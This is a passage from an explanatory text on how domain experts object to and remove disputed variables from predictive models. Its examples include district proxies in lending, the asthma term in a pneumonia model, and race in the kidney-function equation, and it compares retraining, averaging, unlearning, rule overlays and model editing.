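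Stricter aims move premiums further from individual risk. The insurer could put both cars in one class and charge everyone €630, so that a driver's class reveals nothing about sex. A woman with a small car would then pay €230 more than her expected claims, and a man with a sports car €270 less. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that classes can be made only so similar in their mix of protected groups before some premiums must depart from individual risk. The insurer can shift money between classes to even out the average effect on each group, but this can push individual premiums further from risk. The gap between premiums and risk varies widely, even between classifications that are equally similar in their mix of groups.

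### Which dependence the expert objects to

A retrained model can pass a causal test while still inferring the disputed variable. Suppose, as in CAFÉ's location example, that the district shares a common cause with income and job tenure but does not affect them. Moving the applicant out of the district would then leave the retrained model's score at 9, and CAFÉ would report no influence, even though that score still reflects a two-thirds chance that the applicant lives in the district.

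The expert therefore has to say what is wrong with using the district. If the objection is only that the lender looks at addresses, retraining the model without the district is enough. If the lender also shouldn't treat people differently because they probably live there, it needs to use averaging. If residents shouldn't get lower scores on average for any reason, neither method is enough, because both still count income and residents may earn less.

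Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, separate the last two objections with an artificial example. Expected claims depend only on a permitted input, X₁, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic, D. Once the permitted inputs are known, D adds no information about claims, so the best-estimate, retrained and averaged prices are all equal to X₁. This price neither uses nor infers D, but it fails three common tests of group fairness:

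- Statistical parity requires the price to be independent of D.
- Equalized odds requires the price to be independent of D among people with the same claims.
- Predictive parity requires claims to be independent of D among people who pay the same price.

In the example, the correlation comes only from this company's mix of customers. A competitor whose customers lacked that correlation could charge the same price and satisfy statistical parity, which makes the test an odd basis for regulation.

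The first company could satisfy statistical parity without charging everyone the same price, contrary to the paper's conclusion. A second permitted input, X₂, has a correlation of 0.9 with D, so a price based on X₁ − X₂/9 would be independent of D. But this price would vary with X₂, which has no effect on customers' expected claims.

### Feature unlearning

Retraining a large model can be slow, and the organisation may no longer have all the original data. Feature unlearning adjusts the existing model to approximate the result of retraining. In the version that Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) propose in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, the analyst sets the unwanted feature to zero in the training records and calculates how the model's parameters, θ, should respond:

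new θ = θ − H⁻¹ [Σ ∇ℓ(changed records) − Σ ∇ℓ(original records)]

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error on a record, which shows how the error changes with each parameter. H describes how quickly the gradients change. A faster version replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant.

For models that multiply each input by a weight, Warnecke and colleagues prove that fitting with a column of zeros is equivalent to fitting without the column. Putting zeros in the training records therefore reproduces retraining without the variable, which gave the applicant 9. But coding "outside the district" as zero and entering that zero only when scoring applicants gave 11.

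They tested the method on simple classifiers for spam, malware, diabetes and income. The version with H stayed close to retraining in accuracy when they changed up to 60 features, while most of the alternatives fell behind at 20 or fewer. Removing 100 features from the malware classifier took 0.63 seconds, while retraining took 6.82 seconds. A lender with a small scorecard would gain little from saving six seconds. The income test erased sex, race and marital status only for randomly selected people, which limits its relevance.

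More fundamentally, the method aims to reproduce the retrained model, so the better it works, the more faithfully it reproduces that model's proxies. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, set a stricter goal. They cite a recruiting model that still favoured men after its developers removed explicit references to gender, because other details, such as attendance at a women's college, remained. Their method minimises

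(1 − λ) × loss of useful information + λ × I(S; Z)

where S is the model's output, Z is the unwanted variable, and I measures how much information one carries about the other. A higher λ puts more emphasis on removing Z.

When I reaches zero, the output is independent of Z, so it satisfies statistical parity. In the example by Lindholm and colleagues, statistical parity would rule out the price based on X₁, even though calculating that price never involved inferring the protected characteristic. The method also uses Z to calculate the output, so the lender would still need everyone's address.

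### Deleting a concept

In image models, a disputed variable may not have a column to delete. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space in a knee X-ray, and then predicts from those concepts alone, so a doctor can object to one of them and ask for its removal.

In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) remove a concept from a model without fully retraining it. They hold the concept's output at zero and estimate what the first stage would have been if it had never learned the concept. They then adjust the second stage to match and delete the empty parts. This changes the model for all future cases, whereas a doctor who corrects a concept's value for one patient changes only that prediction.

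In a test on knee X-rays, researchers removed one of ten concepts at random. The edited model had an F1 score of 0.841, compared with 0.845 for a model retrained without the concept. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) Editing took a little over two minutes, while retraining took more than four hours. Models that kept all ten concepts scored about 0.88, so most of the loss came from removing the concept and very little from editing the model instead of retraining it.

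How much performance drops depends on which concepts are removed. In a test on bird photographs with 112 concepts, removing the ten most influential lowered F1 by more than 0.025, from about 0.780, while removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. These tests measured only predictive performance, so they don't show whether the remaining concepts still carried information about the removed ones. A doctor who objects to a concept because it stands in for a patient's ethnicity, for example, would need to test for that separately.

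### The cost in accuracy

For people with the refused applicant's income and tenure, we can calculate exactly how much accuracy each method loses. Two thirds of them have an expected result of 8 and one third have 11. Giving them all the same score, s, adds this much to the mean squared error:

extra error = 2/3 × (8 − s)² + 1/3 × (11 − s)²

Retraining (s = 9) adds 2, averaging (10) adds 3, and entering "outside the district" (11) adds 6. Retraining will always do best on this measure, because it minimises the same error. A lender that picks the most accurate model that has no district column will therefore tend to pick one that uses proxies effectively.

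The error can also cost money. If a loan breaks even at 10 points, averaging approves a group whose loans average 9, and the lender or its other customers must cover the difference. But when the past results themselves reflect discrimination, as with the clerks' interest rates, a model that removes the discrimination will look less accurate on those records. Part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from the correction the expert asked for.

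Dropping a column may barely change a model's results. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) fitted several types of model to census income data with and without gender. Accuracy and the disparity between men and women stayed almost the same. The paper attributes this to other columns that allowed the models to reconstruct gender, as the husband-or-wife column did in Mazhar and Galhotra's census test.

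### Choosing among equally accurate models

Results like these show that a model can do without the gender column, but not that it can do without information about gender. To test whether it can, the lender can compare the original, retrained and averaged models on records it did not use for training. If all three are about equally accurate, neither the disputed variable nor its proxies add much, and the lender has little reason to keep using them. If only the averaged model does worse, the information helps with prediction, and the remaining question is whether the lender should be allowed to use it.

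The lender can also search more widely, by training many models of different types and keeping every model f for which

error(f) ≤ lowest error found + tolerance

The lender can then choose the model that depends least on the disputed variable, as measured by the kind of dependence the expert objected to. One suitable model shows that the lender doesn't need the variable for that level of accuracy. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the variable is needed, because the search covers only the models and inputs the lender tried.

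The tolerance should reflect how precisely the lender can measure accuracy. With 1,000 test loans, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a model that reaches 79.5% without the district isn't clearly worse. An overall accuracy figure can also hide differences in error between groups. For people with the applicant's income and tenure, averaging gives residents of the district a score two points above their expected result and everyone else a score one point below it.

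Two models with the same accuracy may disagree about many individual applicants, so switching will help some and hurt others. The lender should fix the tolerance and the rule for choosing a model before it looks at which applicants would gain or lose. In medicine, specialists made a similar switch when they replaced a kidney-function formula that included race with a version that leaves it out.

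## Changing a model through comments on its explanations

In the cases described so far, the expert objected and an analyst made the repair. Researchers have also built systems in which an expert's edit to an explanation directly changes later decisions. The edit can alter inputs before they reach the model, change a term inside the model, or guide its retraining.

### Rule overlays

A rule overlay usually adjusts a model's output. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, built one that adjusts the input and needs no retraining. A separate program first fits a short set of if-then rules to the model's predictions. An approved loan might then come with this explanation:

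age over 26, income over 50,000 and a master's degree → approve

Suppose an expert changes the first condition to "age over 30". The system stores the old rule, the new rule and an instruction for applicants who fall between them:

if 26 < age ≤ 30, set age to 25

The model would approve a 28-year-old with a master's degree and an income of 60,000. This applicant meets the old rule but not the new one, so the system runs the model again with the age set to 25, one year below the old limit. If the model refuses the application at that age, so does the system. A 35-year-old meets both rules, so the system leaves that application unchanged. An edit can also loosen a rule. If it lowers the limit from 30 to 26, the system can raise a 28-year-old's age to 31 before running the model.

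The second run tests whether age was decisive. The model may still approve the applicant at 25 because of strengths that the short rule leaves out. In that case, the applicant gets the loan if the constraint is soft, because the model's second answer stands. A hard constraint makes the expert's rule override that answer, so the lender refuses. Daly and colleagues intend hard constraints for matters such as regulatory compliance.

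### Deleting a condition

An expert who objects to a variable will usually want to delete a condition, not move a limit. When an edit keeps the rule's outcome, the system needs a transformation, t, that satisfies

e′(x) = 1 if and only if e(t(x)) = 1

where e is the old rule, e′ is the edited one, and 1 means that the applicant meets the rule. In the lending example, one rule might be "income of at least €40,000, at least three years in the job and an address outside the district → approve". If the expert deletes the address, residents who meet the other two conditions must pass the old rule after the transformation. The system therefore has to present them to the model as living outside the district. The applicant who scored 8 now scores 11 and gets the loan.

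The edited rule doesn't help a resident with an income of €50,000 and one year in the job, because it still requires three years. This person scores 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 and would score 11 in another district. The expert has deleted the district from one rule, but the model still deducts three points from every resident that rule doesn't cover.

The result also depends on which rule the expert edits. Someone reviewing a refusal would probably see a refusal rule, such as "income below €50,000, at most three years in the job and an address in the district → refuse". Deleting the address from this rule makes it apply to more people. An applicant outside the district with an income of €40,000 and three years in the job now meets it. The system presents this applicant as a resident, the score falls from 11 to 8, and the lender refuses. The edit removes the difference between residents and non-residents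 by extending the penalty to everyone who meets the other two conditions. To lift the penalty instead, the expert has to edit the approval rule.

### Tests of the overlay

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets, covering tic-tac-toe positions, banknotes, bank marketing and breast cancer. They ran each of three experiments 50 times, shuffling the data each time. A program made the corrections in place of a human expert. It took them from rules learned on the complete dataset, including the records used for testing, so the corrections drew on more information than a real expert would have.

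In the first experiment, they retrained the model whenever a new batch of data arrived and used the overlay in between. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings, and usually did better than hard ones because they still used what the model had learned. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, since fixed rules determine who has won.

In the second, they trained the overlay's model on only the first batch and compared it with a model they kept retraining. The overlay lost little on the banknote data, but on tic-tac-toe the other model overtook it after one retraining.

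The third experiment started with a model trained on only 2% of the data. Soft constraints soon did worse than a method that retrained on ten new labelled cases at a time, while hard constraints soon did better. Soft constraints move an input across the edge of a rule, which changes the prediction only if the model has learned something like that rule, and this model had learned too little. Daly and colleagues suggest retraining when the gap between the soft and hard results grows.

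### Whether the edited rule is a true explanation

Under a hard constraint, the edited rule decides the cases it covers, so the lender can truthfully quote it. But it may refuse more applicants than the expert intended. The original rule described one way to qualify for a loan. After the edit, the system refuses everyone aged 27 to 30 who met the old rule, even those the model would have approved for other reasons.

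A soft constraint can make the rule false for the person who receives it. For example, a 28-year-old gets a loan if the model still approves them when its input gives their age as 25, even though the edited rule requires applicants to be over 30. The system returns a description of the changed input along with the rule. For the explanation to be accurate, the lender would have to pass this description on, telling the applicant, "We assessed your application as if you were 25."

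### The asthma case

An overlay works around the model, but in a generalized additive model (GAM) the expert can edit the model itself. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model has the form

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

where each f is a curve or a set of bars showing how one input moves the prediction. These graphs are both the explanation and the model, so redrawing one changes every prediction that uses it.

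The standard example of such an edit is the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, traces the problem to a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk patients who could stay out of hospital. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules revealed the pattern. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the doctors thought the pattern was probably truly in the data, because they considered asthma so serious a risk that such patients were probably admitted at once. Their comment both rejected the variable and explained where the pattern came from.

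The team knew they could repair the neural networks by dropping the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they abandoned the networks because nobody could read them to find other patterns like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care that made them appear low-risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct the weight by hand.

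Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

### Editing a term instead of deleting it

GAM Changer is a program that displays each graph and lets a user drag, smooth or delete parts of it. In an early account of the program, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *GAM Changer*, put the asthma term at −0.2. Suppose a patient's other terms and the constant β₀ add up to −2.2. The model converts the total score into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)):

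| Treatment of the asthma term | Value | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | −0.2 | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| Delete it | 0 | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| Redraw it (invented value) | +0.2 | −2.0 | 11.9% |

Deleting the term removes asthma from the prediction, but the doctors believed that asthma was dangerous for patients who went untreated. An expert who agrees may prefer to redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Unlike deletion, this requires an estimate of how much the risk should rise, which is hard to make because hospital records contain few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care.

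Deleting some variables, such as age, would make no sense. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumped between the ages of 86 and 87 and dropped sharply after 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. Wang and colleagues, working with a physician, drew a straight line from 81 to 87 and held the predicted risk constant after 100. In a sample of 5,000 people, the edit for the oldest patients affected 28, produced two extra false alarms among them and lowered accuracy by 0.0004. GAM Changer also showed that women were overrepresented among those 28.

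A physician on the team made similar edits to a model of sepsis treatment trained on the records of 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. Many of the very low blood pressure readings were probably errors, but the physician raised the risk for them anyway because missing sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening, false alarms do more harm than missed cases. They planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital, but their paper reports no results for patients.

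In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) advises developers to keep a suspect variable during training and to delete or edit its term afterwards. If they drop asthma before training, related inputs such as wheezing can absorb part of its effect, as happens whenever a lender retrains without the district. Deleting the term afterwards leaves the other terms unchanged. Some additive models, including the one for pneumonia, also have terms for pairs of inputs, so an expert who deletes the asthma graph has to check those terms for any effect of asthma that may remain.

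Caruana adds that the unedited pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, including the intensive care that asthmatic patients receive. The hospital's correction would make the insurer's predictions worse.

### What users of GAM Changer reported

The seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model rated it 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it full marks for enjoyment. They also gave top marks to two of its tools, one for deleting an effect and one for forcing a curve to move in a single direction. Wang and colleagues recruited the participants through a GAM software library's online forum, so the participants already liked this kind of model. Each session lasted only about an hour.

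Two participants who worked in finance said they already had to remove odd patterns from their models, because lenders must explain refusals and applicants would not understand the reasons. They change the model itself instead of just leaving an awkward variable out of the letter to the applicant, so the simpler explanation is true.

Others were more cautious. One thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer keeps every version, records the reason for each edit, and requires users to confirm all edits before saving. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards don't stop someone from adding a harmful bias.

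### Explanatory interactive learning

Many models have no separate term for an expert to edit, so they must be retrained to reflect the expert's comment. In explanatory interactive learning, the system shows an expert one case at a time, along with its prediction and an explanation. Daly and colleagues summarise a 2019 version by Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting, which uses LIME explanations. If the prediction is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the prediction is right but relies on the wrong input, the expert marks that input as irrelevant. The system then creates copies of the case that differ only in that input, gives them the same label, and adds them to the training data.

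Another approach leaves the data alone and penalises the model for responding to the marked input, Z:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (∂f/∂x_Z)²

The derivative measures how much the output, f, changes with the marked input, and a larger λ makes any such change more costly.

Both approaches can reduce direct influence without dealing with proxies. Suppose the lender copies every past loan, switching the address and keeping the result, and adds the copies to the training data. Among people with the same income and job tenure, the average result is then the same at either address. A flexible model trained on these records gives the refused applicant a score of 9, the same score as a model retrained without the district column. A very strong penalty has a similar effect, because it also forces the model to give both addresses the same score.

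The expert has to judge the prediction as well as the variable. If the expert marks the district as irrelevant but agrees that the applicant should be refused, the system adds a copy of the applicant's record with an address outside the district and the label "refuse". This trains the model to refuse people whom the lender used to approve.

### Counterfactual training

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) builds explanations into the training process. Before training starts, someone marks the inputs that people can't change, such as age. The paper calls these inputs "protected", whether or not the law protects them.

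In each round of training, the program takes a sample of records and searches for a counterfactual for each one. It pairs each counterfactual with a real record that has the desired outcome. The model then learns by minimising

prediction error + λ₁ × [s(counterfactual) − s(real record)] + λ₂ × error on slightly altered inputs + λ₃ × penalty on extreme scores

where s is the model's score for the desired outcome. The second term pushes the model to score real successful applicants above artificial ones, so that future counterfactuals will look more like real people.

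If the two records in a pair differ in age, the model could separate them by giving more weight to age. To prevent this, the program replaces the real record's age with the counterfactual's age before it compares them. In a linear model with weights θ, the bracket equals

−Σ θⱼ × (real valueⱼ − counterfactual valueⱼ)

When the ages are equal, the difference for age is zero, so this term doesn't change the weight for age. It does increase the weight on other useful inputs, which makes age matter less by comparison. But the model can still learn to use age from the ordinary prediction error.

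Altmeyer and colleagues prove that the method lowers a linear model's relative sensitivity to a protected input under certain conditions. One condition is that the inputs are uncorrelated among people with the same outcome. The proof therefore doesn't cover many proxies, which the researchers warn can undermine the protection in practice.

The experiments used neural networks. For each of four real datasets, the researchers protected an age variable and measured how sensitive the model was to it and how much the other inputs had to change to reverse a prediction.

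| Dataset | Sensitivity, ordinary training | Sensitivity, counterfactual training | Size of change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.74 | 0.48 | 4% smaller (not significant) |
| California housing | 0.05 | 0.04 | 44% smaller |
| Credit card default | 0.20 | 0.00 | 18% larger |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.16 | 0.71 | 66% smaller |

The last two rows show that a lender that wants to reduce its model's reliance on age has to measure that reliance, and can't infer it from how much applicants must change to get a different result. On the credit card data, the model stopped responding to age, yet people needed larger changes. On the Give Me Some Credit data, people needed much smaller changes, but the model became more than four times as sensitive to age. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the data may have violated their assumptions, that other parts of the training objective may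 have outweighed the protection, or that their measure of sensitivity may not suit this dataset. Accuracy on this dataset also fell substantially.

No expert commented on an explanation in these experiments. The method could still be used on an existing model, because it also worked when the researchers applied it only in the second half of training.

### Healthcare workers who retrained a diabetes model

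In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) let healthcare workers retrain a model themselves. The 70 participants included nurses, paramedics and trainees with experience of diabetes care. The model was built from 768 patients' records and used eight predictors. Each participant had 15 minutes to raise its accuracy, which started at 80%. They could remove a variable, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or let the program correct problems in the data, then retrain the model and see the new result.

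One group saw explanations of the training data, such as the distribution of each variable and warnings about extreme values. Another saw explanations of the model, given as decision rules and a ranking of the variables by importance. A third group saw both and achieved significantly higher accuracy than either. In that group, 75% of manual changes raised accuracy, compared with 64% in the data-only group and 46% in the model-only group. The third group also reported a heavier workload, but trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

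The result suggests that a list of important variables gives experts too little information. A doctor who sees only that blood pressure ranks highly can't tell that many of the readings are zero. But the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped overall. Participants could also keep trying until the displayed accuracy rose. Because accuracy was measured on the same test records each time, some of the gains may have been luck. Higher accuracy is also the wrong goal for many objections, since by that measure removing the asthma effect from the pneumonia model would have counted as a failure.

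The researchers also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers. Of the ten who saw only explanations of the model, six feared that a wrong change would lead to poor predictions. Several people wanted colleagues to approve changes first, and three asked for a history that would let them go back to an earlier version.

### Rewriting the whole explanation

In *EXMOS*, people could change only the training data. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets them rewrite the model's explanation as a decision tree. Its program, CoExplain, converts the user's tree into an equivalent neural network, so the edited explanation becomes the model. On request, CoExplain then trains the network on data and shows the user an improved tree.

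The user can restrict this training to thresholds, so that "age over 38" might become "age over 40". A variable the expert has deleted then stays out. If the user instead lets the program restructure the tree, the program may add any variable in the dataset, including the deleted one. Users can mark rules they want to keep, but during restructuring, marking a rule only raises the penalty for changing it. An expert who wants to keep the district out of the model would need someone to remove it from the list of available variables.

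Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people recruited at a university, who worked on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. To create disagreement, they trained the AI on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule derived from another. Fifteen people could only read the AI's explanation, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's help.

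| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing brought the model closer to the guideline but lowered its performance on the original data by 19 percentage points when people worked alone and by 9 when they used CoExplain. Whether the edited model is better depends on which of the two datasets future cases resemble. The overall difference among the three groups on the guideline data was not statistically significant, so the gain there is also uncertain.

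People who could edit were much better at predicting the AI's decisions. On the heart-disease task, they were right 84% to 89% of the time before seeing the explanation, compared with 61% for those who could only read. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning. A simpler reason is that people in the editing groups were predicting the results of rules they had written or approved, while the others were predicting the decisions of a model trained on unfamiliar data.

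CoExplain also influenced its users. One participant wanted to use the age of a house but decided to go along with the program after it kept dropping that variable. That may be sensible for someone with no knowledge of the housing market. It would be a poor outcome for a credit expert with an ethical objection, because CoExplain's suggestions are designed for accuracy and similarity to the user's tree, neither of which shows whether using a variable is fair.

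### Speed, reach and mistaken edits

The mechanisms differ in how quickly they act and in whose decisions they change:

| | Rule overlay | Edited additive model | Retraining on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | At once | At once | After retraining |
| To undo it | Delete the stored rule | Restore the old term | Restore the old model |
| People affected | Those between the old and new rules | Everyone whose value has a new score | Potentially everyone |
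| Main side effect | The rule and the decision may disagree | Related inputs keep the influence they had | Related inputs may gain influence |

Undoing an edit restores the old behaviour only for future cases, so the organisation still has to find and review the decisions made while the edit was in place. Retraining can also erase an edit. If a hospital retrains its pneumonia model on similar records, the model will probably learn the asthma pattern again, and someone will have to repeat the edit. The overlay avoids this problem because it stores the expert's rules separately and keeps applying them after the model changes.

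None of these methods resolves disagreements between experts. Daly and colleagues assume that stored rules never conflict and leave checking for conflicts to a separate analysis. Without that analysis, an applicant's result could depend on which of two conflicting rules the program reads first. In an additive model, the last saved edit overrides earlier ones. Retraining on contradictory comments can produce a compromise that neither expert wanted, with no record of the dispute in the model. One participant in the *EXMOS* interviews described how such a dispute could arise, saying that some endocrine specialists might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes, while nurses did not. The organisation has to settle disagreements before an edit takes effect, so it needs a procedure for approving and logging changes.

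An expert can also be wrong, and the best method for a justified objection may be the worst for a mistaken one. In the earlier example, subtracting room temperature from a skin sensor's reading gave the correct score, 1 − 2 = −1. If a doctor deletes the room term after training, the score becomes 1. If an analyst instead retrains the model without that term, and the noise variance is 4, the best weight on the sensor falls from 1 to 0.2 and the score becomes 0.2. Both scores are wrong, but retraining gives the smaller error because it adjusts the weight on the remaining input. The same kind of adjustment creates proxies in the lending and asthma examples.

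Testing the edited model on past records would reveal the doctor's mistake, because accuracy would fall. But accuracy can also fall after a justified edit, as it would if a hospital removed the asthma effect. A reviewer who sees accuracy fall should therefore ask the expert why the records might be misleading. The doctors on the pneumonia project could have answered that question.

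## Objections to variables in medical models in use

Kidney specialists knew that removing race from the equation for estimating kidney function would make some estimates less accurate, and they measured the loss of accuracy before recommending the change. Their study compared two removal methods described earlier, entering the same race value for everyone and retraining the equation without race, on patients whose kidney function researchers had also measured directly. The other well-documented case is a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested that model before and after its maker revised it, but the maker had changed several things at once.

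### Race in the kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. To measure it, doctors have to give the patient a substance and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation that guidelines recommended was

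estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The last factor raises the estimate by 15.9%. Its designers included it because earlier studies had found that Black participants had higher creatinine levels, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR.

Critics objected that race is a social category and not a biological one, that sorting patients into "Black" and "non-Black" ignores the variety within each group, and that the race factor might contribute to racism in medicine. Some critics were kidney specialists, including Nwamaka Eneanya, who co-wrote a 2019 article on the consequences of using race to estimate GFR and later helped develop the replacement equation. In September 2020, four members of the US Congress asked a federal health agency to review medical algorithms that use race. Some hospitals dropped the race factor,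 which gave every patient the estimate for a non-Black person, although nobody had compared the results with measured GFR.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, made that comparison. They also refitted the equation without race, using data on 8,254 people, of whom 31.5% were Black. For the same men, the refitted version is

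estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

They then tested all the equations on 4,050 people from 12 other datasets. The first two rows of this table show what the equations give for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5. The other rows give the test results, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| | Old equation | Race term dropped | Refitted without race |
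|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate if the man is Black | 62 | 54 | 56 |
| Estimate if he is not | 54 | 54 | 56 |
| Median error, Black patients | 3.7 too high | 7.1 too low | 3.6 too low |
| Median error, non-Black patients | 0.5 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |
| Gap between the groups' errors | 3.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Refitting the equation halved the error for Black patients compared with dropping the race term. But it did so by raising everyone's estimate, so non-Black patients' estimates became too high and the gap between the groups stayed the same. In effect, the refitted equation gives every patient about a third of the old race adjustment. Applying that fraction to the man's unadjusted estimate of 53.5 gives 53.5 × 1.159^0.315, or about 56, where 0.315 is the share of Black people in the data used for fitting. When Inker and colleagues varied that share from 0 to 100%, the error in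 each group changed but the gap between the groups did not.

No equation based only on creatinine, age and sex could have closed the gap, because it would give the same estimate to any two people with the same three values. In these data, Black people had a higher measured GFR on average than others with the same values.

The old equation was also biased. It overestimated kidney function in Black patients by more than in others, which could make their disease look milder than it was. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the old equation was accurate for Black patients and underestimated kidney function in everyone else, but the gap between the two groups was again the same.

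These errors are modest by clinical standards. With each of the three equations, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value, which is accurate enough for many decisions. The errors matter more near a threshold, and doctors treat a GFR below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease. The Black man in the table is just above 60 under the old equation and below 60 under either replacement. A non-Black man of the same age with a creatinine level of 1.4 moves the other way, from 58 to 61, when the laboratory switches to the refitted equation.

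### A second blood marker

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter out of the blood. The existing equation based on cystatin C alone had never included race. Inker and colleagues found that it had little bias in either group, but its individual estimates were less reliable than those based on both creatinine and cystatin C. An equation that combined the two markers, without race, put more than 90% of estimates within 30% of the measured value in both groups, and had a smaller gap between the groups than either creatinine-only equation without race.

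Later evidence is broadly consistent with this but less precise. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 review, pooled five tests of equations that combine the two markers. The equations overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 in both groups, but for Black participants the margin of error ran from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6. Some of the pooled equations still used race.

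Race was in the equation as a rough proxy for whatever raises creatinine without affecting the kidneys. The second marker, cystatin C, supplies some of that missing information from the patient's own blood, which neither dropping race nor refitting the equation can do, so the equation no longer has to rely on the patient's group. However, *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* describes the cystatin C test as relatively expensive and not widely available, and gives this as the reason that US kidney organisations recommended the refitted creatinine equation for general use.

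### Adoption and past decisions

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in July 2020. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, its members included kidney specialists, pharmacists, geneticists, statisticians and laboratory experts, who spent ten months comparing the options. They judged each on six criteria, including its accuracy, its consequences for care and how easily laboratories could adopt it. They relied mainly on the study by Inker and colleagues, four of whom sat on the task force, and recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to the refitted creatinine equation.

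European laboratory specialists reached a different conclusion. *CYSTATIN C* reports that their federation still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. It also wants laboratories to use cystatin C more. The 2009 equation without the race term, shown in the table's "race term dropped" column, is more accurate for non-Black patients than the refitted equation but leaves the error in Black patients' estimates. The US figure of 7.1 may overstate that error in Europe, since a 2013 study of African Europeans found grounds for a smaller adjustment than the one for African Americans.

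Changing the equation corrected only future estimates. Under US transplant rules, adults who are not yet on dialysis start accruing waiting time once their GFR falls to 20 or below. The old equation gave Black patients an estimate of 20 from a blood result that would have given anyone else about 17, so some Black patients started accruing time later. In January 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the US waiting list, began requiring transplant hospitals to look for Black candidates who had lost time in this way and apply to have it restored.

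### The dispute over race adjustment

Researchers who defend the adjustment point to accuracy, and the table partly supports them. Of the three creatinine equations, the one with race had the smallest gap between the groups. Inker and colleagues note that a lower estimate could bring Black patients earlier diagnosis and treatment. It could also lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease in people who don't have it, or to withhold drugs that are unsafe when GFR is low. For non-Black patients, a higher estimate could lead to missed disease or to treatment that their kidneys can't safely handle.

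Critics argue that a racial average is a poor guide to an individual. In most of the studies, participants reported their own race and researchers sorted them into two groups. Someone with one Black parent has to be placed in one of the two, and the choice changes the estimate by 15.9%. The study of African Europeans gives another reason to doubt the adjustment, because a fixed biological difference between races should not need a different adjustment on each continent. But even a crude and objectionable category can carry information that the equation loses without it. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations* attributes the underestimates that result from dropping the race term to higher average creatinine in people of African ancestry.

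Better data could settle part of this disagreement, especially about patient outcomes. Using survey data from 1999 to 2002, Inker and colleagues projected that the refitted equation would lower the estimated number of US adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, with an increase among Black adults and a decrease among others. These projections count diagnoses, so they don't show whether Black patients received treatment sooner or how many lost access to a drug they could have taken safely. Only 579 of the people in the study's test data were Black, and none of the study's participants was acutely ill.

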